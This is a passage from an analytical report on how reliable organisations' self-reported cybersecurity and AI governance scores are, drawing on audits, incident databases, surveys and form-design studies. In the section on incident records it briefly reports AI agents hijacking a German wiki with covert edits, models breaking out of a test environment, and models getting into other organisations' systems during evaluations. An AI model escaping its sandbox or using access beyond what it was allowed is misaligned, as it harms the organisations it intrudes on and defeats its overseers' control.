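MORSECORP is the more instructive case because the documents show what the company knew and when. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired told the company that it met only 22% of the requirements. Its score of 104 could have been an honest mistake until then, but the company did not correct it until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena, so ignorance can't explain the false score during those 11 months. In a 2025 settlement, MORSECORP accepted responsibility for these facts and paid $4.6 million.

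In a third case, the government alleged that Georgia Tech, a university that does defence research, had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist. The university settled in 2025 without admitting liability. A governance form that asks about "your AI systems" allows a similar error, since a respondent can describe only the well-run systems, or an idealised one, and present the score as covering all of them.

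Large gaps can also arise without any dishonesty, because an assessor usually divides each requirement into several parts and fails the whole requirement if one part is missing. The 110 requirements have 320 parts in total, or about three each. Suppose a company does 90% of the parts, considers every requirement more or less met, and reports a score of 110. If the missing parts are spread at random, about 27% of the requirements will lack at least one, because 0.9 to the third power is 0.73. The company would then lose about 85 points and score about 25, even though the person who reported 110 may have believed it. This kind of error is still far too small to explain a score of −170.

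Contractors' confidence in their scores doesn't help in judging how common this is. Two vendor-commissioned surveys in 2026 put the share of confident contractors at 65% and 96%. Even if the surveys had agreed, their results would still be self-reported.

The Pentagon planned to replace many of these self-assessments with certificates from outside assessors. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, which began to appear in contracts in November 2025, would increasingly require contractors with sensitive information to have one. Third-party certification was suspended in July 2026. While it is on hold, the government has to rely on contractors' own scores, the few assessments its own staff can carry out, and the threat of prosecution.

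### Why these gaps may not be typical

These two cases don't show that American contractors typically overstate their scores by 250 points. They became public because the government took action against the companies, and it has little reason to pursue a contractor whose score was eight points too high. Whistleblowers, who bring many such cases, are also more likely to come forward over a large overstatement than a small one.

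Selection of this kind can make a modest problem look much worse than it is. Suppose that the overstatements of 1,000 contractors follow a bell curve with an average of 20 points and a standard deviation of 40. Around 30% of the contractors would then be understating their scores or reporting them correctly. Yet the worst of the 1,000 would typically be about 150 points too high, and readers who saw only that case in the newspapers would guess an average many times too large. The real cases are more extreme than this example predicts, so the true spread is probably wider or has a long tail of companies that barely tried, but a regulator still can't work out the average from them.

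Time also makes the comparison difficult, because staff leave and suppliers change, so a self-assessment and an audit made two years apart can differ and both be correct. That explanation is hard to believe for LOGZONE, which would have had to dismantle almost all its safeguards in 28 months, but it is often plausible when the scores are closer. AI systems change faster than most office networks, so an audit of a year-old AI self-assessment would partly measure changes since then.

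Audit results also depend on what auditors choose to examine. GovAssure's first reviewers looked at critical systems, which may be better protected than the rest because they get more money and attention, or worse protected because many are old and hard to replace. The result for 58 critical systems therefore can't be generalised to the thousands of others. Similarly, the New South Wales auditors chose agencies where AI use was or could become significant, and GAO has mostly written about agencies that a member of Congress or a law had singled out.

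All of these cases concern security or AI inventories, and only a few involve a score. Cybersecurity scores are probably easier to get right than AI governance scores, because many of the requirements are machine settings that are either present or absent. If companies could misjudge their cybersecurity scores by hundreds of points, there is no reason to expect more accurate answers about human oversight. However, defence contractors needed a score to win work, so they had more reason to exaggerate than a company filling in a voluntary form.

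### Are auditors a sound yardstick?

Every comparison so far has treated the auditor as right, but auditors make mistakes too, and their method affects the size of the gap they find. Suppose that 100 organisations say they have a control and 20 of them are wrong, so the true overstatement is 20%. A strict auditor who wants a document for everything might reject those 20, plus ten that have the control but never wrote it down, and report 30%. An auditor who accepts whatever the organisation chooses to show might catch only half of the 20 and report 10%.

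Auditors and organisations can also disagree in good faith about what to count. GAO told the IRS that a tool for translating computer code and a chatbot for asking questions about that code should be two entries in its inventory. IRS officials replied that they were one entry because staff use both in the same work. If an auditor counts such disagreements as errors, the organisation's error rate depends partly on the auditor's definitions.

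The more serious worry is that auditors have a motive to be lenient. In most commercial audits, the organisation under audit chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor known for unfavourable findings may struggle to find clients. Employers hire their own bias auditors under New York's law, and the independence of those auditors was one of the problems the state found. American contractors choose and pay their certifiers, and European AI providers that need a notified body will generally do the same.

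The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Large polluters there had to hire a private firm every year to measure their emissions and send the results to the regulator. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. For those plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

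Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the most common air pollutant in the study. Independent engineers who took the same readings found that 59% did. So at least 52 of every 100 plants were wrongly certified as compliant, and more than half of all the clean reports were false. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limits. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false report.

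The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether the source of the money mattered more than the repeat visits. It also covered only one industry regulator in one state, and emissions are easier to re-measure than the quality of human oversight. But governance audits probably leave more room for leniency, because they depend more on judgement. If auditors could misreport a number that someone else could measure again the next week, they could also be lenient about whether human oversight is "adequate".

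Paying auditors differently would not help if nobody checks that they are competent. In January 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department had not effectively carried out its own process for making sure that the companies it authorised to certify contractors met the requirements. Those certifiers were the planned remedy for false self-assessments, but their authorisation had much the same weakness as the scores they would replace, because in both cases someone had accepted a claim without sufficient checking.

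The audits in this section therefore deserve different amounts of trust. GAO, the New York comptroller and the Australian audit offices do not depend on the goodwill of the bodies they examine, and they publish their methods. Their main limitation is that they can find only what someone shows them or what left a trace. A bias audit or security certificate that a company bought has the same limitation, and is also subject to the bias toward paying clients that Duflo and colleagues measured. If self-assessments agree closely with bought certificates, both may be too generous.

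## Do self-reported scores predict later incidents?

An audit can show whether a reported control exists, but people who rely on governance scores usually also want to know whether high scorers have fewer failures later. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing organisations' AI governance scores with their later AI incidents. Comparable studies in other fields have had mixed results. For example, American hospitals' self-reported safety scores did not predict deaths, but companies' answers about specific cybersecurity controls did predict insurance claims.

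The nearest AI study, *AI literacy for safe deployment* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025), compares countries. It combines incident reports from 62 countries between 2014 and 2024 with the Tortoise Global AI Index, a ranking of national AI strength. Countries with more AI talent had more reported incidents, which the researchers attributed to "greater exposure and capture", meaning that these countries use more AI and have more people who notice when it fails. The link was weaker in countries whose institutions and regulation were rated more mature on the index. However, the study did not include organisations' self-assessments, and a regulator can't use national averages to predict whether an insurer that reports monitoring its AI will have fewer failures.

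### What incident databases record

Researchers could test self-reported scores by looking organisations up in a public database of AI incidents. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, one of the oldest, and editors review it before publication. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that the database held 657 incidents in May 2024 and that four named people had submitted about half of them. The reports came mostly from American and European news outlets, and Tesla, Facebook and Google appeared most often. If an insurer's fraud model wrongly rejected claims, it would probably enter the database only if a journalist wrote about it. An organisation may therefore have no entries because it is safe or because it is little known.

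Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, screened 1,365 records from this database down to 1,123 from 2020 to 2026, then removed scams, deliberate misuse and other less relevant cases, leaving 480 to analyse. They describe these as "publicly visible AI governance failures" and not a complete census. For each one, they checked news reports for signs that the organisation had taken the post-launch steps described in three sets of rules.

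For 77.1% of the incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires. The share of all organisations using AI that lack monitoring could be different, because the database leaves out organisations whose monitoring prevented a failure. Some of the organisations in the database may also have had monitoring that went unreported, since a newspaper article about a chatbot seldom describes the company's internal checks.

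Another of their results is weaker evidence that monitoring works than it looks. Organisations' own monitoring caught only 24 of the 480 incidents, and outsiders such as journalists and users found the other 456. Mumtaz and colleagues rated 87.5% of the first group as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the second. But they judged compliance partly by how the incident had come to light, so an incident that a company's monitoring had caught was likely to count as compliant. They also warn that companies may fix many of the problems they catch before the public hears of them. The database is useful for learning how AI fails and who notices, but it cannot show how often a particular kind of organisation fails.

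Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, measured how much the database can differ from a fuller record. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. The researchers compared the state's monthly collision counts since 2019 with the number of self-driving incidents in the database. The correlation was 0.12, so one series accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the other. They also sorted each month into one of six phases, from no incidents to a persistently high level. The two sources agreed on the phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Allowing for late news reports did little to improve the match.

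Some mismatch is natural, because the state counts minor scrapes that no newspaper would cover. But journalists watch self-driving cars more closely than almost any other use of AI, so the public record is probably worse for software that sorts CVs or insurance claims. The number of incidents in the database stayed flat while the cars drove many more miles, so the rate per mile seemed to fall, though the decline could have been due to chance. A company's incident count means little unless the reader also knows how much AI it uses.

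Incident records can get even basic facts wrong. In September 2026, an OECD monitor that uses AI to compile entries from the news had at least two entries for one event, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the event to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023. The edits began in mid-May 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. A researcher who matched these entries to a 2025 governance score would count two incidents instead of one and place both before the score instead of after it.

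Databases also define incidents differently. The OECD's definition requires actual harm or a violation of rights, whereas the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes similar inconsistencies in how organisations monitor, report and analyse incidents, which make incidents hard to compare.

### Why good monitoring can look bad

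Suppose one company has 10 AI incidents in a year and catches 80% of them, so it reports eight. Another company has 20 incidents and catches 30%, so it reports six. The second company looks safer even though it had twice as many incidents. In general,

reported incidents = true incidents × share caught × share disclosed

This example assumes that both companies disclose everything they catch.

Reported incidents are an especially awkward test of governance scores, because monitoring raises both the score and the share of incidents that a company catches. If a company introduces monitoring that halves its incidents but triples the share it catches, its reported incidents rise by 50%. A researcher who compared scores with reported incidents could then conclude that good governance makes AI more dangerous.

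In a 2008 study, Tahira Probst and colleagues compared the injuries that 38 contractors on a large American construction site had reported to the safety regulator with medical claims from the same site. They also asked workers about the safety climate, meaning how seriously people at their company took safety. Contractors with a poor climate had failed to report 81% of the injuries they should have, compared with 47% for those with a good climate. At those rates, a contractor with a poor climate would need nearly three times as many injuries as one with a good climate before its official record looked worse.

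In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). This first search missed a fourth incident. Mariam Sunny wrote for Reuters that OpenAI did not disclose the takeover of the German wiki until the news agency reported it.

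The public record in June 2026 included none of these incidents. The company that searched hardest would have looked worse afterwards than any company that had similar incidents but never searched.

### Surveys that ask the same person about both

Consultancies have come closer to a direct comparison by asking executives about their controls and incidents in the same survey. In EY's survey of 975 executives, companies with real-time monitoring and oversight committees reported far fewer AI risks than other companies.

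*Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era*, a more detailed study by the IT services company Infosys, surveyed 1,500 executives and scored their companies against Infosys' own standards for responsible AI. Only 25 companies met the standards in all four areas, and they reported 39% lower losses from AI incidents than the companies in the next two groups.

Twenty-five companies are too few to support the 39% figure. The average company in the survey lost about $800,000 over two years. If the 25 lost 39% less, they lost about $490,000 on average, and one more loss of $8 million among them would raise that average to about $800,000.

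Other results in the Infosys survey point the opposite way. Companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI reported 16% higher losses than companies with smaller teams. Companies that had experienced five or more types of incident also tended to have higher scores than those with three or fewer. Infosys thinks that bigger teams allow more AI projects and detect more problems, and that companies improve their governance by living through incidents.

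If Infosys is right about that last point, the incident came before the score. A company that set up an oversight committee after its chatbot insulted customers would have a high score and a recent incident, and the committee would look useless or harmful. Executives in these surveys describe their current controls and past incidents, so their answers can't show which came first.

A survey like this can also show a link where none exists. Suppose that 40 of 100 companies have an oversight committee, that half of all companies had an incident, and that the two are unrelated. Suppose also that one executive in five claims a committee and denies any incident, regardless of the facts, while the rest answer accurately. Then 52 companies report a committee, and 16 of them, or 31%, report an incident. Of the other 48, half report one. Committees appear to reduce the incident rate by more than a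 third, although they have no effect.

Acquiescence would push the result the other way, and the published results don't show whether the two tendencies cancel out or one dominates.

The incident figures also look unreliable. EY puts the average company's losses from AI incidents at more than $4.4 million, over five times the Infosys figure. EY and Infosys surveyed different people and may have asked about different costs, but a gap that large suggests many executives were guessing.

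McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports that 22% of companies that had invested in responsible AI listed a reduction in incidents as a benefit. To confirm the reduction, an executive would need to know how many incidents the company would have had without the investment.

### Hospitals and company accounts

Medicine allows a cleaner test, because hospitals record every death even if they are bad at noticing mistakes. The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation founded by large employers, asks hospitals each year which recommended safety practices they have adopted. Leslie Kernisan and colleagues compared scores from the 2006 survey with hospital discharge records. They could match 155 of the 1,075 hospitals that had completed the survey, which had more than 1.7 million discharges in total (HealthDay's *Safe Practice Scores Do Not Add Up to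 Fewer Patient Deaths*).

Across four groups of hospitals, ordered from the lowest scores to the highest, the death rates were 1.97%, 2.04%, 1.96% and 2%, according to a news item from the Massachusetts Nurses Association (2009). A later version of the survey, which the Leapfrog Group had cut to 13 practices, did not predict deaths either.

The study could have missed a modest benefit. Each death rate had a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so the top hospitals might have had around an eighth fewer deaths than the bottom ones. Many safety practices also mainly prevent infections, falls or other injuries that patients survive, so death rates miss much of their benefit. *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events*, a review of hospital research, includes a 2019 study by Odell in which staff at 49 American hospitals rated their safety culture. Hospitals with better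 ratings had fewer complications after surgery, according to a national register, but their patients were not significantly less likely to die.

False or empty answers could also explain the result for deaths. A spokeswoman for California's hospitals complained at the time that some of the Leapfrog Group's measures had no link to patient outcomes, and administrators called the questions vague. A weak hospital and a strong one can give the same answer to a vague question.

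More concrete answers were more closely related to performance. Among 1,860 hospitals that the Leapfrog Group targeted, those that had introduced computerised ordering of drugs and tests scored 95.2% on quality of heart attack care, compared with 92.0% for those that had not and 90.1% for those that chose not to answer. The question of whether a hospital has such a system leaves less room for interpretation. The hospitals that did not answer scored lowest, so a voluntary survey may miss the organisations that a regulator most needs to know about.

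Studies in finance usually start with a failure and check what the company had reported beforehand. Since 2004, large American listed companies have had to state every year whether their controls over financial reporting are effective, and their outside auditor must also give an opinion. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their published accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only about a third had disclosed those weaknesses while the accounts were wrong, and that share fell over time.

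The reports are still useful, because an admitted weakness is a strong warning. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 companies will have to correct their accounts because of weak controls, and that 20 of those 60 admit a weakness beforehand, as do 50 of the other 940. Then 29% of the companies that admit a weakness (20 of 70) go on to correct their accounts, compared with 4% of those that don't (40 of 930). But two-thirds of the failures in this example come from companies that reported no weakness, and an official who looked only at admitted weaknesses would miss them.

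*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu, 2015) examined what happened to these companies next and found no evidence that those that had hidden their weaknesses faced more penalties. Companies that had disclosed them were more likely to face lawsuits and changes of management, presumably because the earlier admission proved that managers had known about the problem. Similarly, if a company answers "no" to a question about monitoring on a governance form and an unmonitored system then harms someone, the form becomes evidence against the company.

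### Epidemics, workplaces and cyber insurance

Under the International Health Regulations, countries rate their own ability to detect and contain outbreaks every year and send the results to the World Health Organization. Since 2016, many have also invited outside experts to score similar abilities. Feng-Jen Tsai and Rebecca Katz compared the two kinds of rating in 2018 and found that countries generally rated themselves higher than the experts did.

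COVID-19 was then a test of how well such ratings predict what happens in an epidemic. The best-known comparisons used outsiders' scores, which ought to be more accurate than self-ratings. In 2020 Najmul Haider and colleagues found that neither outside experts' scores nor the Global Health Security Index correlated with how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died of it. A larger analysis of 177 countries, in the *Lancet* in 2022, also found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Infection rates were lower in countries where people had more trust in the government and each other, which the scores did not measure.

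A year later, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found instead that countries with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths, after adjusting for age and for deaths that countries had failed to record. These adjustments matter because well-prepared countries tend to be rich, with older populations and better records of deaths, and both make their official COVID-19 figures look worse. Some of the researchers had worked on the index, so they had an interest in the result, but the adjustments were reasonable. The earlier studies may have missed a real link because they measured the outcome badly. Deaths are hard to compare between countries, and AI incidents will be even harder to compare between companies.

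Research on workplace safety has found a link more consistently. A 2010 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that organisations with a better safety climate had fewer injuries afterwards. The correlation was about −0.24, so climate accounted for about 6% of the variation in injuries. Injuries predicted later climate slightly better, with a correlation of about −0.29. Climate questionnaires that included questions about matters close to injuries themselves produced larger correlations. A governance form with the question "Have your systems caused harm?" would also predict incidents because the question overlaps with the outcome.

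These climate scores usually come from workers, not from a manager who answers for the whole company. Workers have less reason to flatter the company and can see whether people follow the rules, so a questionnaire that only the compliance manager fills in may predict later incidents less well.

The most encouraging results come from cyber insurance. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers on a cybersecurity questionnaire with their later insurance claims. Companies that said they used hardening, which means switching off unneeded features and default settings that attackers exploit, were more than five times less likely to have a successful attack than those that did not. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, made a clear difference only if companies used it for all important data, remote logins and administrator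 accounts. A yes-or-no question about whether a company "uses" it would have grouped those companies with many that had protected a single system.

Insurance gives people better reasons to be truthful than most surveys do. A company that suffers an expensive attack wants to claim, so the insurer hears about incidents that the company would rather keep quiet. A company can also lose its cover if it gives a false answer. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, which had said it used multi-factor authentication and then suffered a ransomware attack. The company agreed to the cancellation.

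Marsh McLennan, the broker behind the study, sells cyber insurance and advice, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Its questionnaire also can't separate the effect of one control from that of a generally competent IT department. Insurers may turn away companies with the worst answers, so the study probably covers a narrower range of companies than a regulator would see.

### Why some tests found a link

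| Field | Who answered | Where the outcome came from | Did the answers predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety practices | Hospital managers | Discharge records | Not for deaths |
| Financial controls | Managers, with an auditor's opinion | Companies' corrected accounts | Most failures followed a clean report |
| Readiness for epidemics | Outside experts | Records of infections and deaths | Only after adjustment for age and missing deaths |
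| Workplace safety climate | Mostly workers | Injury records and workers' reports | Weakly |
| Cybersecurity controls | Companies seeking insurance | Insurance claims | Yes, for specific controls |

The wording of the questions probably explains part of the pattern. The clearest links to later incidents come from questions about how widely a company uses a particular control, such as hardening or computerised ordering. Total scores predicted incidents less well, possibly because they combine important and unimportant controls, so a company can make up for missing monitoring with a well-written ethics policy.

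Incentives may matter as much. A company that lies to its cyber insurer risks losing its cover when it most needs it, whereas a hospital that overstated its safety practices in 2006 risked very little. But the financial reports still missed most of the failures, despite legal duties and outside auditors. The threat of a penalty may not work if a company doesn't know about its weakness, or if admitting it is more dangerous than hiding it.

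Sometimes a control is in place but does not prevent the outcome that researchers chose to measure. A hospital can follow all 13 practices on the shorter survey and lose as many patients as before, because most hospital deaths have causes that those practices don't address. The problem is then the questionnaire's design or the comparison, and more honest answers would not fix it.

Current AI governance forms look more like the hospital survey than the insurance questionnaire. Their questions are broad, most carry little penalty for a false answer, and many add the answers up into one score. On this evidence, a regulator should not assume that a company with a high maturity score will have fewer incidents. An admitted weakness deserves more attention than a high score, as it did in finance.

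### A study that could settle it

A good test for AI would start with organisations that use the same kind of system for the same purpose, such as software that sorts job applications. Otherwise, differences in harm might only reflect what the systems are used for, since medical AI can cause more serious harm than software that recommends films. Each organisation would complete a governance form before the follow-up began, and the researchers would record the date, every individual answer and every refusal to take part.

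Auditors would then check the answers of a random fifth of the organisations against evidence. Without this step, if scores didn't predict incidents, it would be hard to tell whether the answers were false or the controls existed but didn't prevent incidents. A regulator would check more answers in the first case and rewrite the form in the second.

For the next two or three years, people who had not seen the scores would count incidents, using the same definition for every organisation. They would then divide each system's total by the number of decisions it had made.

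Researchers could not rely on the organisations' own reports, because of the detection problem, but they could measure how large it is. Suppose outside reviewers examine a random sample of decisions at each of the two companies described earlier and find half of all incidents. At the first company they find five, four of which the company had already caught. This suggests that the company caught about four-fifths of all its incidents, so its eight reports imply a total of 10. At the second company the reviewers find 10 incidents, of which the company had caught three, so its six reports imply a total of 20. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake. The method underestimates the total if the company and the reviewers both tend to find the obvious incidents, so the reviewers should choose decisions at random instead of following up complaints.

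The study should also test what happens when respondents have something to gain. The researchers could promise confidentiality to a random half of the organisations and tell the rest that their answers will be public. If the confidential answers predicted incidents and the public ones did not, the problem would lie in the incentives rather than the form.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 10% of low-scoring organisations have a serious incident each year, and good governance cuts this to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within one year, researchers would need about 870 organisations, half with high scores and half with low ones. If one in five high scorers had exaggerated and belonged in the low group, the rate among high scorers would be 6%, and the researchers would need about 1,440 organisations. By comparison, Fifth Quadrant's 2025 panel had 418 respondents.

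Counting smaller failures would reduce the number needed, because there are more of them. The reviewers could use the share of wrong decisions in each sample as the main outcome, and ask organisations to report near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, lists whether to include near misses and whether reporters are anonymous among the main design choices. Near misses would need separate analysis, since a well-run organisation is likely to report more of them.

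The EU will be well placed to run this study once its rules for high-risk AI apply, from December 2027 for most uses, because providers will then have to assess their own systems and report serious incidents to the authorities. Regulators would also have to add the random audits and the sampling of decisions, and plan both before the first self-assessments arrive, because nobody can properly audit a company's 2027 answers in 2030. Insurers that ask applicants about their AI controls could run a smaller version sooner, since they receive both the answers and the claims.

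## Which changes make the answers more trustworthy?

Regulators can improve their forms before anyone runs such a study. Asking for evidence with each "yes" and then auditing a random sample of the answers is the most promising combination, but also the most expensive. Invented questions, fictional examples and confidence grades are cheaper, but each deals with a narrower problem. Most of the evidence comes from students, job applicants, polluters and defence contractors, so the size of any effect on AI governance forms is uncertain.

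### Evidence for every "yes"

A respondent who must attach a record to a "yes" has to find the record first. Two New South Wales agencies reported an approved cyber security plan that did not exist, and they would probably have noticed the mistake if they had needed to send a copy.

Psychologists have tested a similar requirement on job applicants. In 2002 Neal Schmitt and Charles Kunce asked candidates for a government job to give details supporting some of their answers about past experience, and candidates claimed less on those questions. A 2003 study of students by Schmitt and colleagues also found lower scores, but asking for details did not make the answers better at predicting performance. Some people may have dropped true claims to avoid writing out the details.

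The same could happen on a governance form. Suppose 40 of 100 organisations have a control. The percentages in the first two rows are invented, and the rest follow from them:

| | No evidence needed | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with the control that say "yes" | 95% | 80% |
| Organisations without it that say "yes" | 30% | 10% |
| "Yes" answers that are true | 68% | 84% |
| "No" answers that hide a real control | 5% | 13% |

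An official who grants licences would prefer the second column. But a small firm with good habits and poor records would look worse than it is.

A designer should also ask for evidence that the activity itself produces, such as the most recent check report with its date. Otherwise, the insurer's compliance manager could attach the approved monitoring plan to her "yes" even though nobody has run the checks since March. A language model can write a plausible report in seconds, so a system log or a copy held by an outside party is stronger evidence.

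Documenting 12 "yes" answers at 15 minutes each takes three hours, or 27 hours for nine systems. A form could reduce this time by asking only for the title, date and holder of each record, and only for the controls that affect a decision.

Interviews are another way to get more than a bare "yes". *International data measuring management practices* compares ways of surveying firms and concludes that open-ended questions give better answers than closed ones but cost more. In *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025) describe an assessment of AI governance at a multinational with more than 50 business units. The assessors began with interviews, then switched to asking for written answers first and using shorter interviews to clarify specific points, which let them include more people. They also checked what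 people told them against project documents.

Confidence is a poor substitute for records, as American defence contractors show. In August 2026, *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that contractors were growing more confident while their ability to prove compliance fell behind. The same week, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high.

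### Invented controls

A designer can also include a few controls that do not exist and see who claims to have them. Psychologists call this the overclaiming technique. In *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), Paulhus, Harms and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with 150 names and terms, from historical events to consumer products, one in five of which was made up.

The researchers calculated two scores from the answers. Accuracy measures how well someone tells real items from invented ones, and bias measures how readily they claim to know items of either kind. In a preliminary study of 44 students, accuracy correlated at 0.48 with scores on an IQ test, and bias correlated at 0.40 with how knowledgeable the students thought they were. Reversing the rating scale for one group of items made no difference, so a general tendency to agree probably did not explain the result. In later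 studies, the bias score still worked when the researchers warned people about the invented items or told them to fake good answers.

A larger test, however, found minimal support for using invented items to measure misrepresentation. In *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?*, Ludeke and Makransky compared what 704 adults reported about their personality and ability with ratings from people who knew them and with test results.

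A respondent to a governance form might claim 16 of 20 real controls and two of five invented ones. If she claims missing controls as readily as invented ones, she has claimed 40% of the real controls her organisation lacks. Her organisation then has about 13 of the 20, because 13.3 + 0.4 × 6.7 ≈ 16.

It is doubtful that people exaggerate about real controls as often as they claim invented ones. A manager may exaggerate about monitoring, which every company is supposed to have, but never claim a protocol she has not heard of. Five invented items are also too few to judge one person. Someone who falsely claims one in five of the controls their company lacks, and claims invented controls at the same rate, would claim none of the five invented ones 33% of the time.

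Governments publish many of their forms, so respondents would soon learn which items were invented. Honest respondents would waste time looking for a protocol that does not exist, and some would trust the regulator less afterwards. Invented items are therefore better suited to an anonymous survey of a sector than to a form used to make decisions.

### Rating fictional firms

Anchoring vignettes address the problem that two managers can mean different things by "eight out of ten". Respondents rate their own organisation and several short descriptions of fictional ones on the same scale. Everyone rates the same descriptions, so differences in those ratings reflect differences in people's standards.

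King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, cite the economist Amartya Sen's example of how badly self-ratings can mislead. People in Kerala live longer than those in any other Indian state but report the most illness, while people in Bihar, who have much worse medical care, report the least. AI governance self-assessments could show the same reversal if firms with expert staff notice more of their own shortcomings.

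Suppose two managers rate their firms on monitoring, along with three fictional firms:

| | Manager 1 | Manager 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own firm | 8 | 6 |
| Firm A lists its AI systems but never checks them | 7 | 2 |
| Firm B checks some systems once a year | 9 | 5 |
| Firm C has outsiders check every system monthly | 10 | 9 |

Manager 1 gave the higher rating, but she placed her firm between A and B. Manager 2 placed his between B and C, so his firm is probably better monitored.

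The method assumes that respondents judge the fictional firms by the same standard as their own, and that they all understand the descriptions in the same way. The first assumption is likely to fail when respondents have a stake in the result, since a manager who wants a high score can be generous to her own firm and strict with the others. Vignettes also can't correct for ignorance. The insurer's manager believes the monthly checks still take place, so she would sincerely place her firm above B.

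King and colleagues recommended asking for the self-rating first. Later experiments by Daniel Hopkins and Gary King favoured putting the fictional cases first, because the examples help everyone use the scale in the same way. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* also reports that merging the two steps into one direct comparison ("Is your firm better than firm B?") made answers less consistent and less informative.

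King and colleagues usually used five to seven vignettes per topic, so a form on 20 topics would need at least 100 extra ratings. A designer who asks for countable facts needs vignettes less. They make most sense for the few broad questions that facts can't settle, on forms that firms use for learning or benchmarking.

### Confidence grades

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used to attach a confidence grade to contractors' cybersecurity scores. The Defense Acquisition Regulations System's *NIST SP 800–171 DoD Assessment Requirements*, a contract clause from 2022, had three grades:

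- "Low" meant that the contractor had assessed itself.
- "Medium" meant that government staff had reviewed the self-assessment, read the documents thoroughly and talked to the contractor.
- "High" meant that they had also verified that the safeguards were in place as the contractor described.

Adding a grade takes almost no effort and reminds readers that nobody has checked the score. But every self-assessed score got the same grade, so an honest 110 and a false one like LOGZONE's would both have been "Low", and a subcontractor didn't need a higher grade to win work under the clause. The department removed the references to self-assessment when it rewrote the clause in 2026, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*.

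Grading each answer would be more useful than grading the whole form. Each grade could show whether the respondent only stated the answer, named a record, had a colleague confirm it, or had an outsider check it. A reader could then see, for example, that a company backed its "yes" on monitoring with a dated report but gave no evidence for its "yes" on staff training.

The top grade should also require information about the outside evaluator. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 published evaluations of advanced AI models from zero to two on how fully they described the evaluation. The average score was 0.35 for describing what access the evaluators had and 0.15 for describing who chose and paid them. Without that information, readers can't tell a strict check from a friendly one.

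A government can't give everyone the top grade, either. When the Pentagon suspended its certification requirement in July 2026, it cited the cost to small businesses and a shortage of assessors (Department of War, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that there were around 100 assessors and that experts thought the programme needed thousands.

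The department then asked industry for its views, including on "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities" (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026). SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that more than half of the respondents supported the pause. The Cyber AB's *Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden RFI* argued that contractors had already tried self-assessment and that it had failed. The Cyber AB oversees the assessors, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the LOGZONE and MORSECORP scores support its argument. If self-assessment is unreliable and there are too few auditors to visit every organisation, the obvious compromise is to visit a random sample.

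### Correcting the total from a sample of audits

Suppose 56% of the organisations in a sector report a control. Auditors check a random sample and find that 95% of the organisations that have the control had said "yes", as had 30% of those that lack it. If *t* is the true share with the control, then

0.56 = 0.95*t* + 0.30(1 − *t*)

which gives

*t* = (0.56 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.40

Of every 100 organisations, 40 have the control, and 38 of those say "yes". Another 18 say "yes" falsely, so a "yes" is correct 68% of the time.

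The correction can be no more reliable than the audits it is based on. If the 30% comes from 50 audits, its margin of error is about 13 points, so the real figure could be anywhere from 17% to 43%, and the corrected rate could be from about 25% to 50%.

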